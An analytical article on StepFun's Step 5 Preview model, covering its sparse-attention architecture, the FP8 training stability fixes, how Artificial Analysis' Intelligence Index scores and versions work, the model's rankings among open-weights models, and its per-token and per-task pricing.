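StepFun was not the first to do this, and 智东西 mentions DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) as a predecessor. DSA scores each earlier token separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 both use it, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang software, whose example configuration for GLM-5.1 selects 2,048 tokens. Methods that are now in use differ a good deal in the size of the unit they select:

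| Method or model | Tokens per unit | Tokens selected | Units to score in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 1 | 2,048 | 1,000,000 |
| Qwen Sparse Attention | 4 | 2,048 | 250,000 |
| Step 5 Preview | 8 | 4,096 | 125,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 128 | 2,048 | about 7,800 |

Small units make the selection more precise, because the model doesn't have to take irrelevant neighbours along with each useful token. But large units take less computation to search, and they let the GPU read memory more efficiently, in longer stretches. StepFun chose fairly small blocks and compensated by selecting twice as many tokens as the others.

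StepFun also chose a different kind of attention from DeepSeek, which combines DSA with multi-head latent attention (MLA). In MLA, the model stores one compressed vector per token, and all the heads derive their keys and values from it. In a third option, multi-query attention (MQA), all the heads share a single set of keys and values.

According to StepFun, a sparse method has to deal with the computation the search requires, the inefficiency of computing on scattered pieces of text, and the trade-off between selecting precisely and limiting how much data the GPU reads. GQA makes all of these worse than MQA or MLA would, probably because each GQA group makes its own selection, while one selection can serve all the heads in MQA or MLA. Eight groups may select eight different sets of blocks, in which case the GPU uses each piece of data for only an eighth of the heads.

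StepFun chose GQA anyway because it was more accurate on long texts in the company's experiments and easier to run on several GPUs. Eight sets of keys and values can go on eight GPUs, one on each. A single shared set is harder to divide, and the simplest solution is to put a full copy on every GPU. The accuracy advantage is more important to users, but 智东西 gives no figures for it, so it is hard to say how large it was.

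Neighbouring tokens tend to need the same parts of the text, so the model recovers some of the lost efficiency by combining the selections of adjacent tokens and processing them together. If two tokens each select 512 blocks and share 90% of them, the GPU has to load about 560 blocks instead of 1,024.

This should also help with speculative decoding, where the model checks several neighbouring drafted tokens at once. *Speculative Decoding with Blockwise Sparse Attention*, a research note from the chip company MatX, estimates the effect of this overlap for a hypothetical model with 3 billion active parameters. When all the drafted tokens select the same text, the GPU can do over 3.5 times as much arithmetic per byte read as when they all select different text. The gain in ordinary use would be smaller, because this figure compares the best case with the worst and assumes that loading the model's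 weights takes no time.

### Keeping the training stable

During training, the software works backwards from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient that gives the size and direction of the adjustment to each weight. In a deep network, an error can grow at each layer it passes through, and one extreme gradient can undo a lot of earlier progress. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that such spikes, though rare, often make training unstable, causing oversized adjustments followed by slow recovery or failure.

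These problems can be expensive. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an earlier large language model, on 1,024 GPUs, it had to restart training 40 times in the first nine days. CLOVA (2025), the AI division of the Korean company Naver, blames most of the trouble on low-precision numbers combined with the way the layers were arranged.

StepFun trained Step 5 Preview largely in FP8, an 8-bit number format, because it is fast and cheap. StepFun ran into exploding values and gradient spikes, so it made three changes.

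**Hidden states in FP32.** The hidden state is the vector that a token carries from layer to layer. As StepFun added layers, a few very large entries of this vector grew out of control. Storing it in FP32, a 32-bit format, reduced the extreme values almost tenfold with little overhead. Rounding may explain part of the problem. Every layer adds its result to the hidden state, so once an entry is large, a low-precision format can lose small contributions from later layers entirely. In the 16-bit format BF16, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because the next number the format can represent is 1,004.

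**Normalization scales in FP32.** A normalization layer brings a vector back to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Step 5 Preview uses a zero-centred version, which stores each scale as its difference from 1. Developers often push stored parameters gently towards zero during training, and Ceramic AI, an AI company, points out that in this version doing so pushes the scale towards 1, which leaves the entry unchanged. StepFun found that a parameter exactly at a critical value could repeatedly switch a channel on and off, making the output oscillate. The critical value is probably −1, where the scale is zero. In BF16, the next available scale above zero is about 0.004, so a tiny adjustment can switch the channel on. Using FP32, which has much smaller steps, largely stopped the oscillation.

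**Clamping extreme gradients.** StepFun traced the spikes to certain layers in the middle of the network, not to bad data or the output, although repeated data seemed to make them worse. The spikes grew by several orders of magnitude within a few layers but involved very few entries. StepFun limits 0.00004% of the entries in each layer's gradient, or one in 2.5 million, and found that the training curve became much smoother.

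The usual remedy, gradient clipping, shrinks the whole gradient when it gets too large. If one entry is a million times its normal size, clipping reduces all the others to almost nothing, so the model learns very little from that step. Huang and colleagues criticize clipping for cutting large adjustments indiscriminately and for needing a carefully chosen threshold. Their method keeps the gradient's direction and replaces its size with an estimate based on recent steps. StepFun's method changes the direction slightly but leaves nearly every entry unchanged.

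The evidence for these changes is better than the evidence for 92 layers, because StepFun could observe the effect of each change directly. For example, the post includes a chart of the training error before and after clamping. The changes show that StepFun found a way to train a network this deep, but not that the depth was worth it.

StepFun suspects that the spikes occur because redundant layers repeatedly amplify the same signals, which raises a small doubt about whether all 92 layers are useful. Redundancy is a known problem in deep transformers, where later layers often change the hidden state only a little. If some layers do nearly the same thing as their neighbours, the model has fewer useful steps of reasoning than its depth suggests. Researchers can test this on the published weights by removing layers one at a time and measuring how much worse the model gets.

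### What StepFun has not disclosed

StepFun has not disclosed what text the model learned from, how many tokens there were or how much computing power the training used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens for this model. Without the number of tokens, outsiders can't calculate the total number of operations or the cost of training.

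StepFun has also not explained its post-training in any detail. In this stage, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions, use tools and finish long tasks. 市象 reports that StepFun keeps a ledger of every training sample from creation to use and loses fewer than 1% of them. That suggests a well-run process, but it doesn't show how much the samples teach the model.

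Post-training may matter as much to an agent's performance as any part of its architecture. The finished Step 5 has the same architecture as the Preview, but Faisal reports that it scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, against 29 for the Preview. Most of that 11-point gain therefore probably came from training that StepFun has not described.

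## What a score of 44 measures, and why it later read 29

Step 5 Preview's score of 44 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests. The score later fell to 29 because Artificial Analysis replaced half of the index, by weight, with mostly harder tests. There is no sign that the model got worse, but the drop is still informative because at least one stronger model gained points from the same change.

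### The ten tests

The score of 44 comes from version 4.3 of the index, which the changelog on Artificial Analysis' home page dates to 7 September 2026, 13 days before StepFun released the model. The table takes its weights from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 and its descriptions from the company's methodology page. An "AI judge" is another language model that marks the answers.

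| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce business documents from thousands of project files (91 tasks) | AI judges apply a checklist and compare the work with other models' |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | Do office tasks from 44 occupations (220 tasks) | AI judges compare the work with other models' |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce (657 tasks) | Software counts the objectives met; breaking a rule scores zero |
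| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Program and run systems from a command line (66 tasks) | Every test must pass |
| SciCode | 10% | Write Python code for scientific problems | Software runs the code |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions on 42 topics | AI judge; 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding wrong answers |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | Answer questions about long professional documents (100 tasks) | AI judge; the answer must meet every criterion |
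| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | Combine facts from about 100,000 tokens of documents (100 questions) | AI judge |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions (2,158 questions) | AI judge |
| CritPt | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems (70 problems) | The test's authors grade the answers on their own server |

AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt have private questions or answers, and together they make up 45% of the index. Privacy matters because developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out.

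AA-Omniscience gives two results. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 40% and its hallucination rate is 50%, so it earns 4 of the 10 index points for accuracy and 2.5 of the 5 for avoiding wrong answers. If it had guessed on the last 30 and got 5 right, its accuracy would have risen to 45% and its hallucination rate to 100%. Its total would have been 4.5 points instead of 6.5.

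### Turning Elo ratings into points

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA together make up a quarter of the index, and neither produces a percentage of correct answers. AI judges look at two models' work on the same task and pick the better one, and Artificial Analysis converts the results of many such comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. (On AA-Briefcase the checklist results also count. Artificial Analysis treats them as matches, which the model with the better checklist result wins.)

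The index needs a number between 0 and 1, so Artificial Analysis uses this formula:

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest AA-Briefcase rating in late October, at 1812 Elo. That rating converts to (1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656, which at a weight of 15% adds 9.8 points to the model's index score. Ratings of 500 or less count as zero, and ratings of 2500 or more count as one. Between those limits, a gain of 100 Elo adds 0.75 points to the index score.

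The choice of 500 and 2000 is fairly arbitrary, and it affects what the score means. When Artificial Analysis introduced GDPval-AA v2 in June, it set the performance of human experts at 1000, so a model whose work the judges rated equal to the experts' would have a component score of only 0.25. A score of 44 therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 44% of its answers right or is 44% as good as a person.

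A model's Elo rating also depends on the other models rated, so it can fall just because better models arrive. To keep this from changing old index scores, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model.

### What raises the 44 and what lowers it

GDP.pdf lowers Step 5 Preview's score. In late October the best result by any model on this test was 33%, so Step 5 Preview earned at most 3.3 of the 10 points available, and its average on the other nine tests was at least 45. The test is hard because an answer must meet every criterion to get any credit, and there are about 13 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks.

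Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably lowers the score a little too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a slightly higher index score of 47, got 39.9% on that benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which had one of the two highest index scores at the time, got 59.1%.

AutomationBench-AA and AA-LCR probably raise Step 5 Preview's score. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, and GLM-5.3, one of the two leading open-weights models before Step 5 Preview came out, got 62.2% on it. StepFun's much weaker Step 3.5 Flash got 54% on an earlier version of AA-LCR in March. But each test makes up only 5% of the index, so a result 20 points above the model's average on either one would add one point.

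AA-Briefcase has the largest weight of any single result, so it can change the score the most. For a buyer who wants the model for office work, its AA-Briefcase rating is a better guide than the score of 44.

### From version 4.3 to version 5

On 28 September, Artificial Analysis' page on StepFun still showed Step 5 Preview at 44. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 of the index on 27 October and version 5.0.1 in November. By 22 November, its page showed 29.

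| Test | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15%, with revised questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10%, now HLE-Diamond |
| CritPt | 10% | 10%, now the hard subset of CritPt v2 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | removed |
| SciCode | 10% | removed |
| AA-LCR | 5% | removed |
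| FrontierCode 2.0 | not included | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | not included | 15% |

Both additions are difficult. In FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, the model changes the code of a real open-source project and is graded on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every test.

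In late October, the best results on these tests among models with published weights were 28% and 13%. StepFun had published Step 5 Preview's weights by then, so the model presumably did no better. That would give it at most about 6 of the 30 points that these tests can contribute to the index. At its old average of 44%, it would have earned 13 of those points. If it had scored close to that average on the tests they replaced, the change of tests accounts for at least about half of the 15-point fall.

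CritPt probably explains some of the rest. The new version leaves out 30 of the 70 problems, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and 10 of the others would have scored 57% on the full set, but it would score only 25% on the remaining 40. This change alone would cost it about three points on the index. (The new version also lets models run Python code, which should help them somewhat.)

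Artificial Analysis had to run Step 5 Preview on the new tests to calculate the 29, but the lower score doesn't mean the model did worse on a repeat of the old ones. Artificial Analysis's version history lists no general rerun of the tests it kept. The only change in version 5.0.1 was a regrade of all models' CritPt answers with a more reliable grader. StepFun released no new version of the model between the two scores.

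Step 5 Preview also fell further behind GPT-6 Astra, so a change of scale doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 when Artificial Analysis changed the tests, which widened the gap between them from 9 points to 28. GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from another developer, also fell, from at least 42 on version 4.3 to 32 on version 5.0.

Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for much of the new gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it. If Step 5 Preview scored 13% or less, that difference accounts for at least 7.5 index points of the gap.

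All-or-nothing grading can make such differences look very large. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54% of these tasks, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12%. The second model finishes less than a quarter as many tasks, even though it is only seven percentage points less accurate at each step. But StepFun built Step 5 Preview for long jobs done without supervision, and 29 is probably the better guide for a buyer who wants those jobs finished.

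Training on public questions might also have favoured some models in version 4.3. All the tests that Artificial Analysis removed had public questions, and the private share of the index rose from 45% to 60% with FrontierCode 2.0. But such training can't be the main explanation, because one of the widest gaps is on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public.

### Step 3.5 Flash as a control

Step 3.5 Flash's score fell by more than half, though the model stayed the same. Dataconomy's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), using Artificial Analysis' data, gives it 37.8 on 26 March, when the index was at version 4.0. Artificial Analysis listed it at 17 on 15 September, six weeks before version 5.0, so the fall came entirely from earlier revisions to the index.

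Step 3.5 Flash's results in March show why its score fell so much. Its three best results on tests then in the index were 87% on simulated customer support for a phone company (τ²-Bench Telecom), about 83% on multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 67% on following precise instructions (IFBench). Artificial Analysis removed all three tests between June and September. Among the tests that stayed, Step 3.5 Flash had scored 39% on SciCode and about 19% on Humanity's Last Exam. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which have a combined weight of 25% and are hard even for the best models.

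There is a complication with the 17. StepFun also has an updated version of this model, Step 3.5 Flash 2603, and Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.5 Flash 2603* describes that model's 17 as an estimate. The original model's identical score may be one too. An error of a few points would hardly matter against a fall of 21, and models from other companies moved in the same direction:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
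|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Step 5 Preview | – | – | 44 | 29 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 38 | – | 17 | – |

The version 4.1 scores come from a 17 July article by Artificial Analysis (2026). In less than two months, the scores of two leading models fell by 10 and 12 points.

Scores are therefore comparable only within a version. On version 4.3, which covers both models, Step 5 Preview scored 44, 27 points more than Step 3.5 Flash's 17. Comparing Step 3.5 Flash's March score with Step 5 Preview's September score would suggest a gain of only 6 points, and using Step 5 Preview's November score would suggest a loss of 9. Likewise, the finished Step 5's score of 40 is comparable with Step 5 Preview's 29, not its 44.

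For this reason, Raschka (2026) stores the version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 index scores in separate fields in a gallery of model designs. Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which tracks models' ability over time on one continuous scale.

### How much one number can tell a buyer

The index allows fairer comparisons than developers' own results because Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same instructions and tools. Developers choose which tests to publish, which rival models to include and which settings to use. Artificial Analysis also retries a failed request up to 30 times so that a bad connection doesn't count as a wrong answer. StepFun quoted the 44 in its launch announcement, so Artificial Analysis must have had access to the model before the public did, but StepFun didn't do the grading.

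A broad average is also harder to game than a single test. SciCode makes up one tenth of the index, so a developer would have to prepare a model for most of the other tests as well to raise the overall score much.

The weights, however, are a choice, and nobody can prove that AA-Briefcase deserves three times the weight of AutomationBench-AA. In Raschka's figures, Mistral Large 4, a French open-weights model, scores 41 on knowledge work, 19 on coding, 13 on science and 32 on general knowledge. Equal weights give a total of 26, while the 30-20-30-20 split that version 4.3 used for its four categories would give 28. Changing the weights has a modest effect here, but an accounting firm and a laboratory would get very different performance from the model, which the total doesn't show.

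The AI judges are another weakness. Artificial Analysis judges the comparisons in AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the index. It uses three judges to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. That should help, but a judge could still favour a writing style that all three companies' models share and StepFun's doesn't. The index is also mainly in English, so it is a poor guide to how well Step 5 Preview handles a Chinese annual report, for example.

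Small gaps between models mean very little. For earlier versions of the index, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way, based on repeated runs of certain models. An interval of this kind covers the variation from running the same tests again. It doesn't cover the luck of which tasks are in the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a model with a result of 40% could easily have got 28% or 52% on a different set of 66 similar tasks. That is 1.2 index points either way from one test, and a rough calculation for all ten gives about two points either way. (Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of this luck, so a comparison between them is somewhat more reliable.)

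Grading adds a little more uncertainty. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several of its AI judges in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one moved by 2.7 points.

On this evidence, Step 5 Preview was clearly behind GPT-6 Astra in September and clearly ahead of StepFun's earlier models. Whether it ranked above Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was much less certain. 爱范儿's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026) celebrated Step 5 Preview for overtaking Kimi K3 within a day of launch, but the two were at most about two points apart.

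## What 25th of 200 means

Step 5 Preview ranked 25th among the 200 models that Artificial Analysis put in its comparison class, all priced above $1 per million tokens. The site covered 653 models in total. Once StepFun published the weights, the model's comparison class became large open-weights models, among which it ranked much higher but no longer looked cheap.

### How the class was chosen

The launch listing gives the rules that Artificial Analysis uses to decide which models to compare:

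- It compares an open-weights model only with other open-weights models of similar size. The size classes are up to 4 billion parameters, 4 to 40 billion, 40 to 150 billion, and more than 150 billion.
- It compares a proprietary model with proprietary and open-weights models in the same price band. The bands are below $0.15 per million tokens, $0.15 to $1, and above $1.
- It compares reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with models of both kinds, but it compares non-reasoning models only with each other.

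Step 5 Preview is a reasoning model and was proprietary at launch, so its class depended only on its price. Input and output have different prices, and Artificial Analysis combines them by assuming three input tokens for every output token:

(3 × $1.00 + $2.70) / 4 = $1.425 per million tokens

That put the model in the top band. If StepFun had charged half as much, the result would have been about $0.71, and the model would have had different competitors and probably a different rank, even with the same score.

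Ranking 25th of 200 puts Step 5 Preview in the top eighth of its class, and it was probably in about the top 4% of all 653 models. Nearly all the models outside its class were cheaper, and cheap models rarely have top scores, so its overall rank was probably not much worse than 25th.

The 24 entries above it may also include some models more than once, because Artificial Analysis often lists a model separately for each setting that controls how long it reasons. In its early December table of large open-weights models, *대형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(>150B)*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appears twice, at "Max" and "High".

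雷峰网's *全球开源前二，阶跃终于回来了* (2026), a favourable review, reported that Step 5 Preview had the fourth-lowest cost per task of 654 models. That can hardly be right, because the launch listing ranked it 27th for cost within its class of 200. The listing site's cost chart showed only a small selection of models by default, and 雷峰网 probably counted those.

### Cheap in one class, expensive in the other

| | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
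|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | $1.00 | $2.70 |
| Median of its launch class | $1.88 | $10.00 |
| Median of large open-weights models | $0.51 | $1.84 |

At launch, Step 5 Preview's input price was 47% below the median of its class and its output price was 73% below. Artificial Analysis called both prices competitive. That is partly because the class includes only models with a combined price above $1, so Step 5 Preview, at $1.425, is bound to be near the cheap end.

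The lower medians come from Artificial Analysis' page on Step 3.7 Flash and are for the large open-weights class. Step 3.7 Flash has published weights and 198 billion parameters, above the 150 billion threshold, and Artificial Analysis describes the comparison group as "other open weight models of similar size". Step 5 Preview has been eligible for the same class since 15 October. Its input price is almost twice the median on that page, and its output price is 47% higher than the median.

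(The page on Step 3.7 Flash is some weeks newer than the launch listing, so prices may have moved a little in between. This could not explain a fall in the median output price from $10.00 to $1.84.)

Artificial Analysis now also quotes another combined price, which assumes 70% of tokens are cached input (text the provider has already processed), 20% are new input and 10% are output. On this formula, Step 5 Preview's price is $0.54. The price bands are still based on the 3:1 formula, but the newer one would have put Step 5 Preview in the middle band at launch. The newer formula probably suits agents better, because agents resend so much text.

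A customer who only wants API access has little reason to care about either class, and would learn more by comparing the price with those of models that are about as good. By that measure, Step 5 Preview was cheap per token when it came out. The obvious comparison in September was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had nearly the same score. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean guide to K3's successor, lists the newer model at $2 for input and $10 for output, 33% less than K3. K3 must therefore have cost about $3 and $15, three times as much as Step 5 Preview for input and more than five times as much for output.

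By late November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Step 5 Preview at a third of the combined price. In the early December table, only two of the top twelve entries had a higher combined price than Step 5 Preview's $0.54. Those two, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, each have at least four times as many parameters as Step 5 Preview.

### Second, third or fourth among open models

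StepFun said at launch that Step 5 Preview was among the top three open-source models. Other publications placed it second, and by late October it was fourth. These claims are compatible because the ranking changed quickly and the sources checked it on different dates.

StepFun made its claim on 20 September, when the two models ahead were almost certainly Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Step 5 Preview passed Kimi K3 the next day, which made it second by 爱范儿's count, presumably behind GLM-5.3. 市象's commentary, which DoNews republished, used the newer rank, and so did 雷峰网 at the end of the month.

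All of them counted weights that StepFun had only promised to publish. StepFun did publish them, so this did little harm, but a company could use the same method to claim a place for a model whose weights it never publishes.

DoNews' headline *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 跻身 AA 榜单全球前三，将于 10 月 15 日开源！* wrongly placed the model in the global top three, although the article itself said top three among open models. The model could rank no higher than 25th overall, because 24 entries were ahead of it in its price class alone.

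When the weights came out, 智东西 repeated the claim that the model ranked in the top three. Eleven days later, 박정환 reported that Artificial Analysis listed it at 43.7 points, fourth among open-weights models. The score still rounded to 44, so the model probably ranked lower because other models had arrived or improved.

GLM-5.3 was presumably still one of the three ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may have been another, since Artificial Analysis lists a version numbered 1017, which looks like a date, and that version scored slightly above GLM-5.3 in November. The third is harder to identify. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through its API by 24 October, but Moonshot AI had only promised to release the weights by 4 November. It therefore qualified under StepFun's method, which counts promised weights, but not yet on a strict count.

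| Date | Place among open models | Source | Models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Top three | StepFun | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (almost certainly) |
| 21 September | Second | 爱范儿, 市象 | GLM-5.3 (almost certainly) |
| 26 October | Fourth | 박정환 | Probably GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and one other |
| 21–22 November | Eighth at best | Scores from Artificial Analysis | Seven models, listed below |

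A model that ranks fourth among all open-weights models ranks fourth or better among the large ones. Step 5 Preview could therefore go from 25th in its class to fourth or better within about five weeks, with the same weights and almost the same score.

### Against the best models in December 2026

The last row of the table uses version 5 of the Intelligence Index, on which Step 5 Preview scored 29. Artificial Analysis ranked at least seven open-weights models above Step 5 Preview on 21 November. The prices below use the newer formula, which includes cached input.

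| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters | Combined price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $1.54 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $0.90 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion | $0.18 |
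| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion | $0.18 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion | $0.19 |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 29 | 600 billion | 27 billion | $0.54 |

Differences of one or two points at the bottom of the table are too small to mean much, so Step 5 Preview could reasonably swap places with the three models just above it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's 17-point lead is very large.

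StepFun's main claim was about efficiency, and Step 5 Preview compares less well on efficiency than on rank alone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Inkling 2 Small and Ling 3.1 Flash all scored at least as well with fewer total and active parameters, at about a third of the price per token.

The best closed models were further ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 57, 11 points more than even Kimi K3.1 Pro. Points are hard to interpret on their own, so some researchers convert such gaps into time by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the lower score.

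*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's new open-weights model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its own index. On that index, the best open-weights models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

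Step 5 Preview was probably more than six months behind by December. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, Ergo scored 323, between Hy4 at 326 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 321. Those two scored 35 and 33 on the Intelligence Index, so Ergo would presumably score about the same, well above Step 5 Preview's 29. If Ergo was 177 days behind, Step 5 Preview should have been at least that far behind.

Step 5 Preview was already at least two months behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. Artificial Analysis had tested both models by 17 July, 65 days before StepFun released Step 5 Preview, and both scored higher than 44 on the version of the index used in September.

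A lag in days is an average over different abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* also reports that it scored 39.4 on the academic questions of HLE-Diamond, against 65.8 for a closed model. On ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding an entire program, the gap was 31.5 to 65.0. A customer might therefore notice hardly any lag in command-line work but would notice a large one when rebuilding a whole program.

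StepFun's finished Step 5 narrowed the gap. Its score of 40 would place it second in the table above if its weights were available. 爱范儿 says it ranks first in the world among tested models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. This fits the table, where the next such model is Hy4 at 35. But the comparison excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, and any closed model whose developer keeps its size secret, as the leading American companies usually do.

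## Price per token and cost per task

Step 5 Preview was cheap per token. It was also cheap per task at launch, though less so, because it wrote much more than most models. StepFun's claim that a task cost one eighth as much as with Claude Opus 5 was correct on the launch figures. Within about five weeks, the cost per task rose from $0.71 to $1.03, at least partly because the price of cached input doubled.

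| | September | 26 October | 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.05 | about $0.10 | about $0.10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $2.70 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| Blended price, per million tokens | $0.51 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Cost per task | $0.71 | $1.03 | $2.35 (new tests) |

### List prices and cached input

The list prices are what StepFun charges for each kind of token. At launch, a job cost:

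(fresh input × $1.00 + cached input × $0.05 + output × $2.70) / 1,000,000

Output includes the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. StepFun's *prompt cache*, a help page for its older models, describes how cached input works. The system automatically checks whether a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If it does, the system reuses the stored results for that part, and StepFun charges less for it.

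The lower price applies only to the beginning of a request, up to the first difference from an earlier one, because the model's results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a program adds new material at the end, only that material is charged at full price, but if it puts the current time at the top of every request, the whole text is charged at full price each time.

The launch discount of 95% was larger than the 80% discount on cached input for Step 3.5 Flash, which StepFun's *Pricing Details* lists at $0.10 for fresh input and $0.02 for cached input.

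Agents benefit most from this discount. In the earlier example, a job has 100 steps that each add 5,000 tokens. If the model writes 1,000 of the tokens in each step, a tool returns the other 4,000, and the agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, it sends 25.25 million tokens of input in total, of which only 500,000 are new.

| | Tokens | Launch prices | Cached input at $0.10 | No cache discount |
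|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 500,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cached input | 24,750,000 | $1.24 | $2.48 | $24.75 |
| Output | 100,000 | $0.27 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Total | | $2.01 | $3.25 | $25.52 |

Without the discount on cached input, the job would cost almost 13 times as much. Even with the discount, cached input makes up 62% of the bill, so doubling its price would raise the total by 62%, even if the two prices people usually quote stayed the same.

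The cost also depends on how reliably the cache works. If it missed 5% of the repeated text, the job would cost $3.18 at launch prices, nearly as much as if the cached price had doubled. Cost also rises faster than the number of steps. Running the same agent for 50 steps would cost $0.69, about a third of the cost of 100 steps.

### Blended price

The current formula for the blended price, from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, is:

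blended price = 0.7 × cached input + 0.2 × fresh input + 0.1 × output

At launch prices this comes to 0.035 + 0.20 + 0.27 = $0.505, and Artificial Analysis showed $0.51 on 28 September. By 26 October its page showed $0.54, and it still does. If the prices of fresh input and output haven't changed, they account for $0.47 of that, leaving $0.07 for cached input. Dividing by 0.7 gives a cached price of about $0.10, twice the original.

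OpenRouter still listed cached input at $0.05 on 8 October, so the increase probably came between then and 26 October. TokenPlans' *StepFun Price* (2026), from a site that tracks AI subscriptions, links to a price entry for Step 5 Preview dated 29 October, which lists uncached input at $1.00. The discount on cached input therefore shrank from 95% to about 90%, but the blended price rose by only 7%.

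The blended price is useful for comparing models quickly, but few customers have exactly this mix of tokens. The 100-step job above cost about $0.08 per million tokens at launch, less than a sixth of the blended price, because nearly all its tokens were cached. A customer who sent an uncached question of 1,000 tokens and got 3,000 tokens back would have paid about $2.28 per million. Token prices also don't compare perfectly between models, because each model divides text into tokens differently and one may need more tokens than another for the same page.

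### Cost per task

The cost per task includes how many tokens a model uses as well as what they cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its per-task measures in June. For each test in the Intelligence Index, it takes the cost of all the tokens used, divides by the number of tasks, and then averages the results with the same weights as the score:

cost per task = Σ wᵢ × Cᵢ / nᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of test i in the index, Cᵢ is the cost of the model's tokens on that test, and nᵢ is the number of tasks in the test.

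The weight given to each test greatly affects the average cost per task. Artificial Analysis spent $918.34 running Step 5 Preview on the whole index at launch. The ten tests contain more than 3,400 tasks, so an unweighted average would be less than $0.27 per task. The published figure was $0.71 because AA-Briefcase, with only 91 long office tasks, makes up 15% of the weighted average, while the 2,158 short questions of Humanity's Last Exam make up 10%. The published figure is therefore closer to the cost of a fairly long job than to that of a typical question.

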